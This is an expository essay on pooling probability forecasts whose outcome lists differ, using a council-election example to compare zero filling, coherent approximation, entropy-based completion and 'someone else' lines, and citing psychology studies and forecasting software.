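According to its source code, the package runs a check, *validate_output_type_ids* (2025), before it averages category probabilities, and stops with an error unless every model supplied the same categories. If they did, the function *linear_pool* calls *simple_ensemble*, which groups the rows by category and takes the mean. Without the check, this would give Davis 0.5. The package therefore neither fills gaps with zeros nor averages over listers. To pool the election forecasts with it, you would first have to add the missing rows and choose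 their probabilities.

The check compares only models that forecast the same target, such as one week in one place. If a model has no forecast for that target, the package averages the other models' forecasts without raising an error. The averaged probabilities still sum to 1, because the probabilities in each of those forecasts do.

Disease forecasters seldom need to fill gaps in this way because the organisers set the categories in advance. In an example from the hubverse, the software project that includes hubEnsembles, every model assigns probabilities to the rate of flu hospitalisations in Massachusetts being low, moderate, high or very high. One model assigns a probability of about 0.00001 to "low", which a forecaster writing their own list would probably have left out.

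### Forecasts that sum to less than 1

The probabilities in some open-ended forecasts do not sum to 1. Goel and colleagues accept any total up to 1 and tell the models not to use entries such as "Other". A model can therefore leave part of its probability unassigned to allow for answers it may have missed.

The pool has a shortfall too, because its total is the average of the forecasters' totals. Suppose Forecaster 2 lowers Baker from 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned. With zero filling, the pool becomes Adams 0.433, Baker 0.3, Clark 0.033 and Davis 0.167, which sum to 0.933. The missing 0.067 is one third of the 0.2 that Forecaster 2 left unassigned.

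Reading the 0.067 as the probability that somebody other than these four will win is correct only if Forecaster 2 meant her spare 0.2 for people whom nobody listed. She may have meant some of it for Clark or Davis, in which case zero filling gives them too little. If she meant all of it for Davis, he should get 0.233 instead of 0.167, and the pool should sum to 1. Rescaling the pool to sum to 1 assumes instead that the 0.067 should be divided among all four candidates in proportion to their pooled probabilities. Most of it then goes to Adams and Baker, even though Forecaster 2 had already given them as much as she wanted.

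Sometimes we can work out where the unassigned probability belongs. In an example from Pettigrew, exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. One person gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, while another gives X 0.2 and Y 0.6 but leaves Z blank. The blank must be 0.2 for the probabilities to sum to 1, so the equally weighted pool is (0.15, 0.5, 0.35). Filling the blank with zero would give Z 0.25 in the pool and make the pool sum to 0.9. Here zero filling violates Extension Invariance, the principle that supported it when the forecasts summed to 1.

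In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), forecasters list only one outcome, their best guess, and give its probability. If the three election forecasters answered in this form, they might write Adams 0.6, Adams 0.5 and Davis 0.5. The pool would then be Adams 0.367 and Davis 0.167, with 0.467 unassigned. It would omit Baker, although he came second in the original pool with 0.367 and all three forecasters thought he had a real chance. The format is adequate for scoring one forecaster's best guess, but it leaves out much of the information needed for pooling.

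### One outcome under two names

If the first step fails to match two names for the same outcome, the procedure splits the outcome's probability between them. Suppose Forecaster 2 writes "Sarah Adams", the others write "Adams", and nobody notices that these are the same person. Zero filling then counts Forecaster 2 as giving "Adams" no chance, and counts the others as giving "Sarah Adams" no chance:

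| | Adams | Sarah Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with zero filling | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

Baker now appears to be the favourite. The total is still 1, so checking the sum does not reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake, treating two people called Adams as one, would give a single entry the combined probability of both.

Matching answers by hand is easy for three short lists but slow for hundreds of questions. A program that accepts only identical spellings would miss "Sarah Adams". Goel and colleagues instead use a language model to group answers by meaning before scoring them. The model receives each new answer together with the existing ones and checks whether it matches any of them.

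### Lists of different fineness

Some entries are neither the same outcome nor separate outcomes, because one includes the other. Suppose Adams and Baker are the only Conservatives in the race. Forecaster 4 joins the group and gives "a Conservative" 0.8 and Davis 0.2. If we treat "a Conservative" as one more name on the combined list, the pool of the four forecasts is:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis | "A Conservative" |
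|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with zero filling | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.200 |

Here zero filling contradicts Forecaster 4's forecast. It assigns 0 to both Adams and Baker, although he gave a probability of 0.8 that one of them would win. It also assigns 0 to "a Conservative" in the other three forecasts, although these give Adams and Baker combined probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.5.

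The figures still sum to 1, but the combined list is no longer an outcome set, because a win for Adams would make two of its entries true. Someone who wants the probability of a Conservative leader might read 0.2 from the list, but the correct average is (0.9 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.8.

The safe remedy is to merge outcomes until all the forecasters' lists match. In the first three forecasts, we add the probabilities of Adams and Baker to get the probability of "a Conservative". The pooled probabilities are then 0.8 for "a Conservative", 0.025 for Clark and 0.175 for Davis. Because the linear pool has the marginalisation property, merging loses no accuracy about the party, but it does lose the comparison between Adams and Baker. To keep them separate, someone would have to decide how Forecaster 4 would divide his 0.8 between them, and Adams's pooled probability could be anything from 0.325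 to 0.525 depending on that split.

Automatic matching may not solve this. Goel and colleagues instruct their language model to match a new answer to an existing one if the new answer means the same thing or is more specific, but not if it is vaguer. With such a rule, the combined list for the election could depend on the order of the forecasts. If Forecaster 4 comes last, "a Conservative" becomes a separate entry because it is vaguer than "Adams". If Forecaster 4 comes first, the model could merge "Adams" and "Baker" into "a Conservative" because both are more specific.

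Pettigrew expects people's probabilities to cover different claims unless someone asks them all the same questions. In published research, for example, one climate scientist might give a probability only for sea levels rising by at least 60 cm by 2100, while another gives separate probabilities for 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. Adding the second scientist's three probabilities makes the two forecasts comparable.

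Adding probabilities is not enough when the groups overlap only partly. In another example adapted from Pettigrew, the only candidates are Adams, Baker and Clark. One forecaster gives only a probability of 0.2 for "Adams or Baker", and another gives only 0.3 for "Baker or Clark". Because one of the three must win, the probabilities of these two events must sum to at least 1. Averaging over listers leaves them at 0.2 and 0.3, and zero filling lowers them to 0.1 and 0.15. Ordinary rescaling cannot fix either result, because it requires a probability for each candidate and neither forecaster gave one for Baker.

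## Does leaving an outcome out mean giving it no chance?

Zero filling treats a forecaster who never thought of Davis the same as one who is sure he will lose. In the council election, Forecaster 2 gave Adams and Baker 0.5 each and listed nobody else. Her list doesn't show why she left out Davis, and the right probability for him depends on her reason.

### Five reasons for an omission

She may have ruled Davis out, perhaps because he has withdrawn from the race. Then 0 is the number she would have written herself.

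She may think Davis is too unlikely to mention. Few people bother to write down a candidate with a chance of one in 200. If she lists everyone she gives at least a 1% chance, her probability for Davis is below 1%, but not necessarily 0.

She may have run out of room, since some studies limit the length of the list. Suppose she can list five candidates in a crowded race, and gives them 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. These sum to 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for the other candidates. If she listed the five she thought most likely, she could still give Davis any probability up to 0.08. An outcome left off such a list of five can have a probability of up to 1/6, because five others are at least as likely.

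She may never have thought of Davis, in which case she has no probability for him. Her record may still give a rough idea of how often she leaves out the winner. If the winner was missing from her list in 10% of similar elections, she should have left about 10% for people she didn't name, and some of that belongs to Davis.

Finally, a forecaster may leave an outcome out because she declines to judge it. An economist who forecasts the cause of the next recession might refuse to put a number on war because she knows nothing about it. Her refusal doesn't support any number, and entering 0 for her would treat her as certain that war won't be the cause.

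### What a total of 1 commits a forecaster to

Forecaster 2's probabilities sum to 1, which commits her to 0 for Davis whatever her reason for omitting him. She should then be willing to sell, for a penny, a ticket that pays £100 if Davis wins. She will gladly sell it if she has ruled him out, but if she forgot him, the offer will remind her of him and she will probably want to change her forecast first. Her total may also be weak evidence of her confidence in the list, because many surveys require that total.

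Pettigrew defends holding forecasters to such commitments, but gives an example where they differ from what someone would say on reflection. Someone gives rain and sun 50% each for tomorrow, then thinks of mist and lowers both numbers to make room for it. The difference can also arise because people lack evidence, not just because an outcome didn't come to mind. If only sea-level specialists give probabilities for narrow ranges, asking what another climate scientist would say about those ranges means asking what she would think if she had become a specialist.

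Using the commitments makes sense if the pool is meant to summarise what a group thinks. But most people who pool forecasts want to know what will happen, and a commitment that a forecaster would abandon on hearing Davis's name is weak evidence against Davis. How much this matters depends on how often people overlook outcomes they would take seriously if someone mentioned them.

### Fault trees with missing branches

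A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They give the main figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

Students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. They estimated how many of every 100 such failures came from each branch, including one for "all other problems". One group of 93 saw the full tree, while groups of 29 and 26 saw trees that lacked three branches each. The table shows their average answers, in percent:

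| | Battery | Fuel | Engine | Starting system | Ignition | Mischief | All other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 26.4 | 19.3 | 7.6 | 19.5 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| No starting system, ignition or mischief | 43.2 | 30.9 | 11.6 | – | – | – | 14.0 |
| No battery, fuel or engine | – | – | – | 35.7 | 34.3 | 7.3 | 22.7 |

If the students who saw no branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief had allowed for those problems, their "all other" figure would have been 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but it was 14.0%. Only about 6 of the missing branches' 39 percentage points moved to "all other". The group that saw no branches for the battery, fuel and engine should have given 61.1% but gave 22.7%.

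If the students had forgotten the missing problems completely, their answers would match the full tree with the starting system, ignition and mischief deleted and the rest rescaled to total 100%. That gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for all other problems. The students' averages are very close to these figures. The match is looser for the other short tree, where complete forgetting would give 16.7% for "all other".

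The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The first group gave "all other" 6.0% and the second gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject allowed for more of what was missing, though still not enough.

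Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of the missing problems (availability). They may be unsure where a problem belongs and count it under a branch that is still there (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have left out only rare problems (credibility). The credibility explanation cannot apply to forecasters who write their own lists, because nobody else chose the outcomes.

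The students also had a line for "all other problems", which many forecasters do not have. If people assign too little probability to that line, forecasters without one will probably leave even less for outcomes they have missed.

### Unpacking an event into its parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found a related effect that psychologists call unpacking. People usually judge an event more likely when its description names specific possibilities than when it gives only a broad category. For example, they tend to give "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" a higher probability than "natural causes", although both phrases describe the same deaths.

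Their theory attaches probabilities to descriptions instead of events. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose each of three candidates has a support of 2 when named. "Someone else" has a support of only 3, less than the 4 that the other two candidates would have together if named separately. A person who considers only one candidate gives that candidate a probability of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. If three people each consider a different candidate, their probabilities sum to 1.2.

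Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
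- 69% for living more than ten years

Exactly one of these must happen, but the averages sum to 164%. When the researchers asked medical students about only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. This fits the theory, because the only alternative to "survive" is "die", which leaves nothing to unpack. It also suggests that people do not simply exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about.

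In another test, 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. About half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got 69% in total on the long list. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

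These doctors had heard of appendicitis, but they gave it and the other unnamed conditions too little probability because the short list did not mention them. So a forecaster who knows that Davis is running may still give him too little probability, or leave him out, if nothing draws her attention to him.

### How the list is divided

The number of entries on a list also affects the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's judgments lean towards equal probabilities for all the events they are asked about. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. This effect is called partition dependence because the judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided. In an early example from *Fault trees*, presenting one branch as two made it seem more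 important.

A simple way to picture the effect is as a weighted average of equal shares and the forecaster's considered opinion:

stated probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × considered probability,

where n is the number of entries and λ is the weight on equal shares. Suppose a forecaster would give Davis 0.05 after careful thought, and λ is 0.2. If her list has four names including his, she states 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09. If it has only "Davis" and "anyone else", she states 0.14. If she leaves him off, zero filling gives him 0. The same opinion can therefore produce 0.14, 0.09 or 0, depending on the list.

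The wording of a question can change the list of outcomes that people have in mind. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich used pairs of questions like this in 2003. In one study, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 0.40 when the wording suggested two possibilities and 0.23 when it suggested one for each candidate.

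Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in four scenarios, including the recommendation letter, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in two other scenarios, one of which tested people's choices between rewards instead of their stated probabilities. The effect is therefore real but probably smaller than the early studies suggested, and it varies with the question. Letting people state a lower and an upper probability does not remove the effect, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

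The forecasts being pooled may therefore exaggerate how much forecasters who list Davis differ from those who omit him, because naming him tends to raise a small probability and omitting him lowers it to 0.

### Learning of a new possibility

Suppose Forecaster 1 has given Adams 0.6, Baker 0.3 and Clark 0.1, and someone then tells her about Davis, whom she had never heard of. She decides to give Davis 0.2, so her probabilities for the other three must fall by a total of 0.2. Philosophers and economists call this kind of discovery "awareness growth", and they disagree about how her old probabilities should change.

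The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old probabilities should keep their ratios. Forecaster 1 would then multiply each of them by 0.8, which gives Adams 0.48, Baker 0.24 and Clark 0.08. Adams is still twice as likely as Baker. In symbols, if the new outcome gets probability d, then

new probability of x = (1 − d) × old probability of x

for every outcome x already on the list. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If Forecaster 1 later learned that Davis had withdrawn, she would divide the other three probabilities by 0.8 and return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

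The rule is attractive when the new possibility has no particular connection with the old ones, because hearing about Davis then gives Forecaster 1 no obvious reason to change her mind about Adams compared with Baker. It is less attractive if Davis appeals mainly to Baker's supporters. Most of Davis's 0.2 might then come from Baker's probability, leaving Adams at, say, 0.57, Baker at 0.14 and Clark at 0.09, so that Adams would be about four times as likely as Baker.

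The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a counterexample in which the new possibility explains away some evidence. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You suspect an affair, which you think is much more likely than mere friendship. Then someone suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The suggestion makes an affair less likely, both overall and relative to mere friendship. The ratio changes because you no longer seem to need an affair to explain the visit.

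A defender of the rule can reply that the suggestion changed more than your awareness. It may also be evidence about your partner, or may lead you to reconsider what you saw. This reply preserves the rule but limits its use, because news of a real candidate nearly always comes with some information about it.

Anna Mahtani, also a philosopher, raises a different problem. You are staying in a flat and, as far as you know, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them probability ½. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, "a tenant is singing" also has probability ½. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give probability 0.2 to that person being the singer. If you keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, each falls to 0.4. But "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6, so it is no longer as likely as "the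 landlord is singing". You can keep both the landlord–Bob ratio and the landlord–tenant ratio only if you give the other tenant 0.

One could apply the rule only to named people and not to categories such as "tenant", but then the answer would depend on which descriptions count as the original outcomes. The same problem would arise in an election if a forecaster knew of one Conservative candidate and one from another party, then heard of a second Conservative. She could keep the ratio between the probabilities of the first two candidates, or the ratio between those of their parties, but not both.

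The Stanford doctors' answers allow a rough comparison with what people actually do. Because each set of answers had to sum to 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have averaged 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis was therefore about 1.6 times that for ectopic pregnancy on the short list, and about the same on the long one. The longer list reminded doctors of conditions they already knew, so this is not true awareness growth, but it shows that a reminder can lower some probabilities by a larger proportion than others.

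Even where reverse Bayesianism is right, it doesn't help fill in the blank for Davis, because it gives a rule for shrinking the old probabilities once d is known but no way to choose d.

### How far off are the zeros?

The error from zero filling is easy to calculate if we know what the forecasters would have said. The pooled probability is too low by

(total weight of those who omitted the outcome) × (the average probability they would have given it).

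In the council election, only Forecaster 3 lists Davis, at 0.5, and zero filling gives him 0.167. The table shows what the pool would be if Forecasters 1 and 2 had both omitted him for the same reason. The numbers in the middle column are only examples:

| Reason for omitting Davis | Probability each would give him | Resulting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled him out | 0 | 0.167 |
| Thought him too unlikely to mention | 0.005 | 0.170 |
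| Had no room for him | 0.08 | 0.220 |
| Never thought of him | 0.2 | 0.300 |
| Declined to judge | no number | cannot be calculated |

Zero filling is exact when the forecasters have ruled Davis out, and nearly exact when they thought him too unlikely to mention. The zero can be far too low when they had no room to list him or never thought of him. If they declined to judge his chances, the zero neither understates nor overstates their opinion, because they have none.

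Zero filling is nearly exact except for outcomes that hardly anyone lists. Suppose one forecaster in 100 gives an outcome 10%, while the other 99 leave it out because each gives it only 0.5%. Zero filling produces an average of 0.1%, but the average of the probabilities they actually hold is about 0.6%. If the outcome happens, the log score is 6.9 instead of 5.1. Omitting one small probability does little harm, but when nearly everyone omits one, the omitted probabilities can add up to most of the total.

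The zeros may also offset an error in the other direction. Forecaster 3's 0.5 may be too high because Davis was one of only three names on his list. If careful thought would lower it to 0.4 and lead the other two forecasters to give Davis 0.05 each, the average would be 0.167, exactly what zero filling gives. But the two errors don't always cancel. The overstatement comes from the forecasters who list an outcome and the understatement from those who don't, so the fewer people list it, the more likely the pooled probability is to be too low.

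## How can the gaps be filled other than with zeros?

Sometimes a forecaster's other numbers determine the missing one, as in Pettigrew's example with X, Y and Z. Call the two forecasters Anna, who gave (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), and Ben, who gave X 0.2 and Y 0.6 and left Z blank. Averaging only over those who gave a number yields a third pool, different from the two already compared:

| | X | Y | Z | Sum |
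|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill Ben's blank with 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 1 |
| Zero filling | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.9 |
| Average over those who gave a number, rescaled | 0.130 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 1 |

Averaging only over the forecasters who gave a number has the same effect as filling Ben's blank with Anna's 0.5, although Ben has only 0.2 left to assign. The rescaling then lowers the averages for X and Y, even though both forecasters gave probabilities for them.

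Extension Invariance excludes the last two methods. In symbols, if Pᵢ is what forecaster i stated and Pᵢ* is the only possible way to complete it over the combined list, then

pool(P₁, …, Pₙ) = pool(P₁*, …, Pₙ*).

The principle does not apply when the remainder could go to several outcomes, as in the version of the council election where Forecaster 2 gave Adams 0.5 and Baker 0.3 and left 0.2 unassigned. Filling in her forecast requires another rule.

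### The nearest coherent forecast

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed one in 2006, the Coherent Approximation Principle. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The principle selects the coherent probabilities p that are closest to the numbers people stated, and it skips the blanks. Closeness usually means the smallest value of

the sum of (p(x) − pᵢ(x))², over every forecaster i and every outcome x that i gave a number for.

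For a simple list of outcomes, you can often do this by hand. You first average the numbers given for each outcome, which gives 0.15 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.5 for Z. These sum to 1.15, so you need to subtract a total of 0.15. You subtract less from outcomes that more people gave numbers for. Two people gave numbers for X and Y and only one for Z, so Z loses 0.075 and the others lose 0.0375 each. The result is 0.1125 for X, 0.4625 for Y and 0.425 for Z.

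If all the forecasters are coherent and answer every question, the method gives the ordinary linear pool with equal weights. It is more useful when the questions are logically linked and people answer different ones. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with two events, p and q:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average of stated numbers |
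|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Each judge's probabilities are coherent, but the averages are not, because they make "p and q" more likely than q alone, which is impossible. The nearest coherent probabilities leave p at 0.675 and put both q and "p and q" at 0.15.

The same researchers point out a statistical interpretation. If the stated numbers are a coherent set of probabilities plus random noise, the principle finds the coherent set that was most likely to produce them. A blank is then just a missing measurement. This suits the economist who declined to put a number on war. It does not suit a forecaster whose list already sums to 1, as the original council election shows:

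| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Nearest coherent forecast | 0.373 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.320 |

Davis's probability nearly doubles, because the method ignores that the other two forecasters had no probability left for him. Clark's drops to 0, although the only forecaster who listed him gave him 0.1. The stated averages sum to 1.4, and to bring the total down to 1, the method subtracts three times as much from outcomes that one forecaster listed as from outcomes that all three listed. This would make Clark's probability negative, so the method sets it to 0. If Clark won, this pool would have an infinite log score.

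### Tests of the nearest coherent forecast

Predd and colleagues tested the principle on five sets of real forecasts, from panels of 17 to 47 people. Students forecast stocks and economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecast the local property market and pollution. Each person judged 34 events, of which 24 were combinations such as "A and not B". The table shows the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, counted once per event, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25:

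| | Stocks | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, uncorrected | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Individuals, each made coherent | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Average of stated numbers | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Nearest coherent forecast | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

The nearest coherent forecast beat the plain average every time, by 0.005 to 0.041. The largest gain was on stocks, where even the improved score is hardly better than the score for answering 50% to everything.

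Some of the gain comes from repairing people's own contradictions. For stock forecasts, making each person's probabilities coherent separately, without any pooling, did better than averaging. Such a repair can never increase the total squared error, because the actual outcomes form a coherent set of 0s and 1s, and moving forecasts to the nearest coherent point never moves them further from any other coherent point.

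The tests are less informative about omissions because the researchers chose at random which events each person judged, so a missing number carried no information about that person's opinion. Someone who writes her own list leaves out the candidates she thinks unlikely, so her omissions do carry information. A later paper on the method, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, recommends it for experts who choose which events to assess. That is reasonable if they skip subjects they know little about, but not if they skip events they think won't happen.

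Computing the exact answer can be very slow for thousands of linked events. Predd and colleagues' algorithm corrects one small group of related events at a time, such as A, B and "A and B", and then repeats the process. It took about 10 seconds on the 1,598 stock forecasts, compared with several hours for an earlier program.

### Pettigrew's objection

The Coherent Approximation Principle violates Extension Invariance. It gives Z 0.425 if Ben leaves Z blank, but 0.35 if he writes down the 0.2 he is already committed to. Counting Anna's 0.5 twice to make up for Ben's missing number makes things worse, since the result is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), which puts Z even further from 0.35.

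Pettigrew proves that no other smooth measure of distance would help, provided it adds up the distances between individual numbers. Suppose Anna gives probabilities for an event and its opposite, and Ben gives one only for the opposite. Writing out Ben's implied probability for the event adds a term to the total distance, and that term is smallest at Ben's probability. The pool therefore stays the same only if it already matched Ben's probability. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, it must also match Anna's, which is impossible if they disagree.

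He also offers an argument from accuracy. Suppose Anna and Ben both state X and Y, and each may or may not write down the number for Z that these imply. The principle then gives:

| Who writes down Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, or neither | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Only Anna | 0.1125 | 0.4625 | 0.425 |
| Only Ben | 0.1875 | 0.5375 | 0.275 |

Whoever writes down Z pulls the pool towards their own forecast. If it is equally likely that both, neither, only Anna or only Ben will write down Z, the results average out to (0.15, 0.5, 0.35), the linear pool of the completed forecasts. The Brier score of an average forecast is better than the average of the individual forecasts' Brier scores, so using the completed forecasts every time gives a better score on average.

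The advantage here is only 0.004, whether X, Y or Z is true. If Z is true, for example, the completed pool scores 0.695 and the Coherent Approximation Principle averages 0.699. The argument also assumes, as Pettigrew says, that whether people state a number is unrelated to how large it is. If people wrote their own lists, Anna would be more likely to include her 0.5 than Ben his 0.2. The pulls would then no longer cancel, and Z would usually get a higher probability than Anna and Ben think it deserves. This is another reason not to use the principle on such lists, although it might score well by luck if the whole group underrated Z.

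### Spreading the remainder evenly

Pettigrew's own rule is to complete each forecast in the least opinionated way and then pool the completed forecasts as usual. He measures how unopinionated a forecast is by its Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −(p(x₁) ln p(x₁) + … + p(xₘ) ln p(xₘ)),

which is highest when all m outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Suppose Anna states only that X has probability 0.8, and Ben states only that Y has probability 0.8. Anna has 0.2 left for Y and Z. Giving it all to Y yields an entropy of 0.50, while splitting it evenly yields 0.64, the maximum. Her completed forecast is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), Ben's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and their linear pool is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

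Completing the forecasts before pooling them affects the result. If you instead consider every pool that Anna and Ben's statements allow and choose the one with the highest entropy, you get (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). This pool is possible only if Anna gives Y zero probability and Ben gives X zero probability, which neither said. Another proposal is to choose the forecast with the smallest total distance to the possible completions, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0), as if both had ruled Z out. Pettigrew rejects both results as too extreme.

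He defends the rule as fair to the people whose opinions are pooled. Someone who writes a textbook on behalf of a scientific community, he says, should not attribute to its members opinions they have not expressed. For a company whose liability is in question, he appeals to the legal standard of a prudent and cautious person. These arguments don't show that the rule predicts well. He argues for it only where the group counts as an agent with views of its own, and leaves open whether it is also right for a plain summary of what people think.

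If the four named candidates are the only ones, the rule gives Clark and Davis 0.1 each for Forecaster 2, who left 0.2 unassigned. The pool becomes Adams 0.433, Baker 0.3, Clark 0.067 and Davis 0.2, which sums to 1. In the original election, her list already summed to 1, so the rule gives the same result as filling with zeros. A candidate she forgot therefore gets a share only if she left some probability unassigned.

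A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on how finely someone has divided the possibilities. Go back to Anna's 0.8 for X and Ben's 0.8 for Y, and suppose that Z covers several people whom the combined list names separately:

| Names that make up Z | X | Y | Z in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.178 |

In the council election, a fourth forecaster who listed eight fringe candidates would cut Davis's share of Forecaster 2's remainder from 0.1 to 0.02, even though nobody had changed their opinion. People show a similar bias towards equal shares when they judge probabilities, and this rule builds it in. Pettigrew lets evidence limit the possible completions, so one could require that the fringe candidates get very little probability, but then somebody has to decide what the forecaster knew.

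An alternative is to divide the remainder in proportion to the other forecasters' average probabilities. Forecasters 1 and 3 gave Clark an average of 0.05 and Davis an average of 0.25, so Forecaster 2's 0.2 would split into 0.033 and 0.167. Davis would get 0.222 in the pool. Splitting a candidate's entry in two no longer changes the result, because the two parts together receive the same share. However, Forecaster 3's high probability for Davis now counts in both his own forecast and part of Forecaster 2's.

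### A line for "someone else"

Organisers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking every forecaster for the probability that the winner is not on her list. Suppose the three council forecasters do this and each answers 0.1:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | 0.10 |

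"Someone else" means something different on each list. Forecaster 1's includes Davis, while Forecaster 3's includes Clark but not Davis. It therefore can't be treated as a fifth candidate and given 0.1 in the pool.

The "someone else" line does give a range. Davis's pooled probability is 0.133 with zero filling and 0.2 if Forecasters 1 and 2 meant all of their "someone else" for him, so it lies between those values. Clark's lies between 0.033 and 0.1. The probability that neither Adams nor Baker wins requires no guessing, because the forecasters gave it 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.267.

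These figures are only as accurate as the 0.1s used to calculate them. The students who saw a shortened fault tree gave "all other problems" 14% when it should have had about 47%, so forecasters probably also leave too little probability for the outcomes they don't list.

Software can also remove the reserve by accident. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, requires the probabilities in a multiple-choice question to sum to 100%. Its "Auto-sum" button distributes whatever is missing in proportion to the numbers already entered. This is harmless when a forecast adds up to 98.5%, but if Forecaster 2 entered only 50% and 30%, the button would change them to 62.5% and 37.5% and remove the 20% she had kept back for other people.

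### Options added later

A new candidate may enter the race after people have made their forecasts. Prediction markets have had to set rules for this because traders have money at stake. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a given outcome happens, so a share's price serves as a probability. A YES share in "Other" pays if none of the named candidates wins, and a NO share pays if one of them does.

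Manifold, a play-money market, handles this with the program *create-answer-cpmm.ts*. In the 2024 version, a new answer splits off from "Other". Suppose the answers are Adams, Baker and "Other", and Anna holds 10 YES shares in "Other" while Ben holds 10 NO shares in it. When somebody adds Davis, Anna keeps her shares and receives 10 YES shares in Davis free. Ben's NO shares turn into 10 YES shares in Adams and 10 in Baker. If Davis wins, Anna gets paid and Ben does not, just as if Davis were still part of "Other".

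When a new answer is split off from "Other", the two starting prices need not add up to the old price of "Other". The program trades with users from a reserve of shares and sets each price from the mix in the reserve. Suppose the reserve for "Other" holds 300 YES and 100 NO shares, which makes the price 100/400 = 0.25, and adding an answer costs 50 units of play money. The program then starts Davis at 0.167 and leaves "Other" at 0.25, so the two prices total 0.417, up from 0.25 for "Other" alone. To bring the total for all the answers back to 1, the program bets against every answer, including Adams and Baker. Davis's opening price therefore comes from the formula and becomes informative only once people trade on it.

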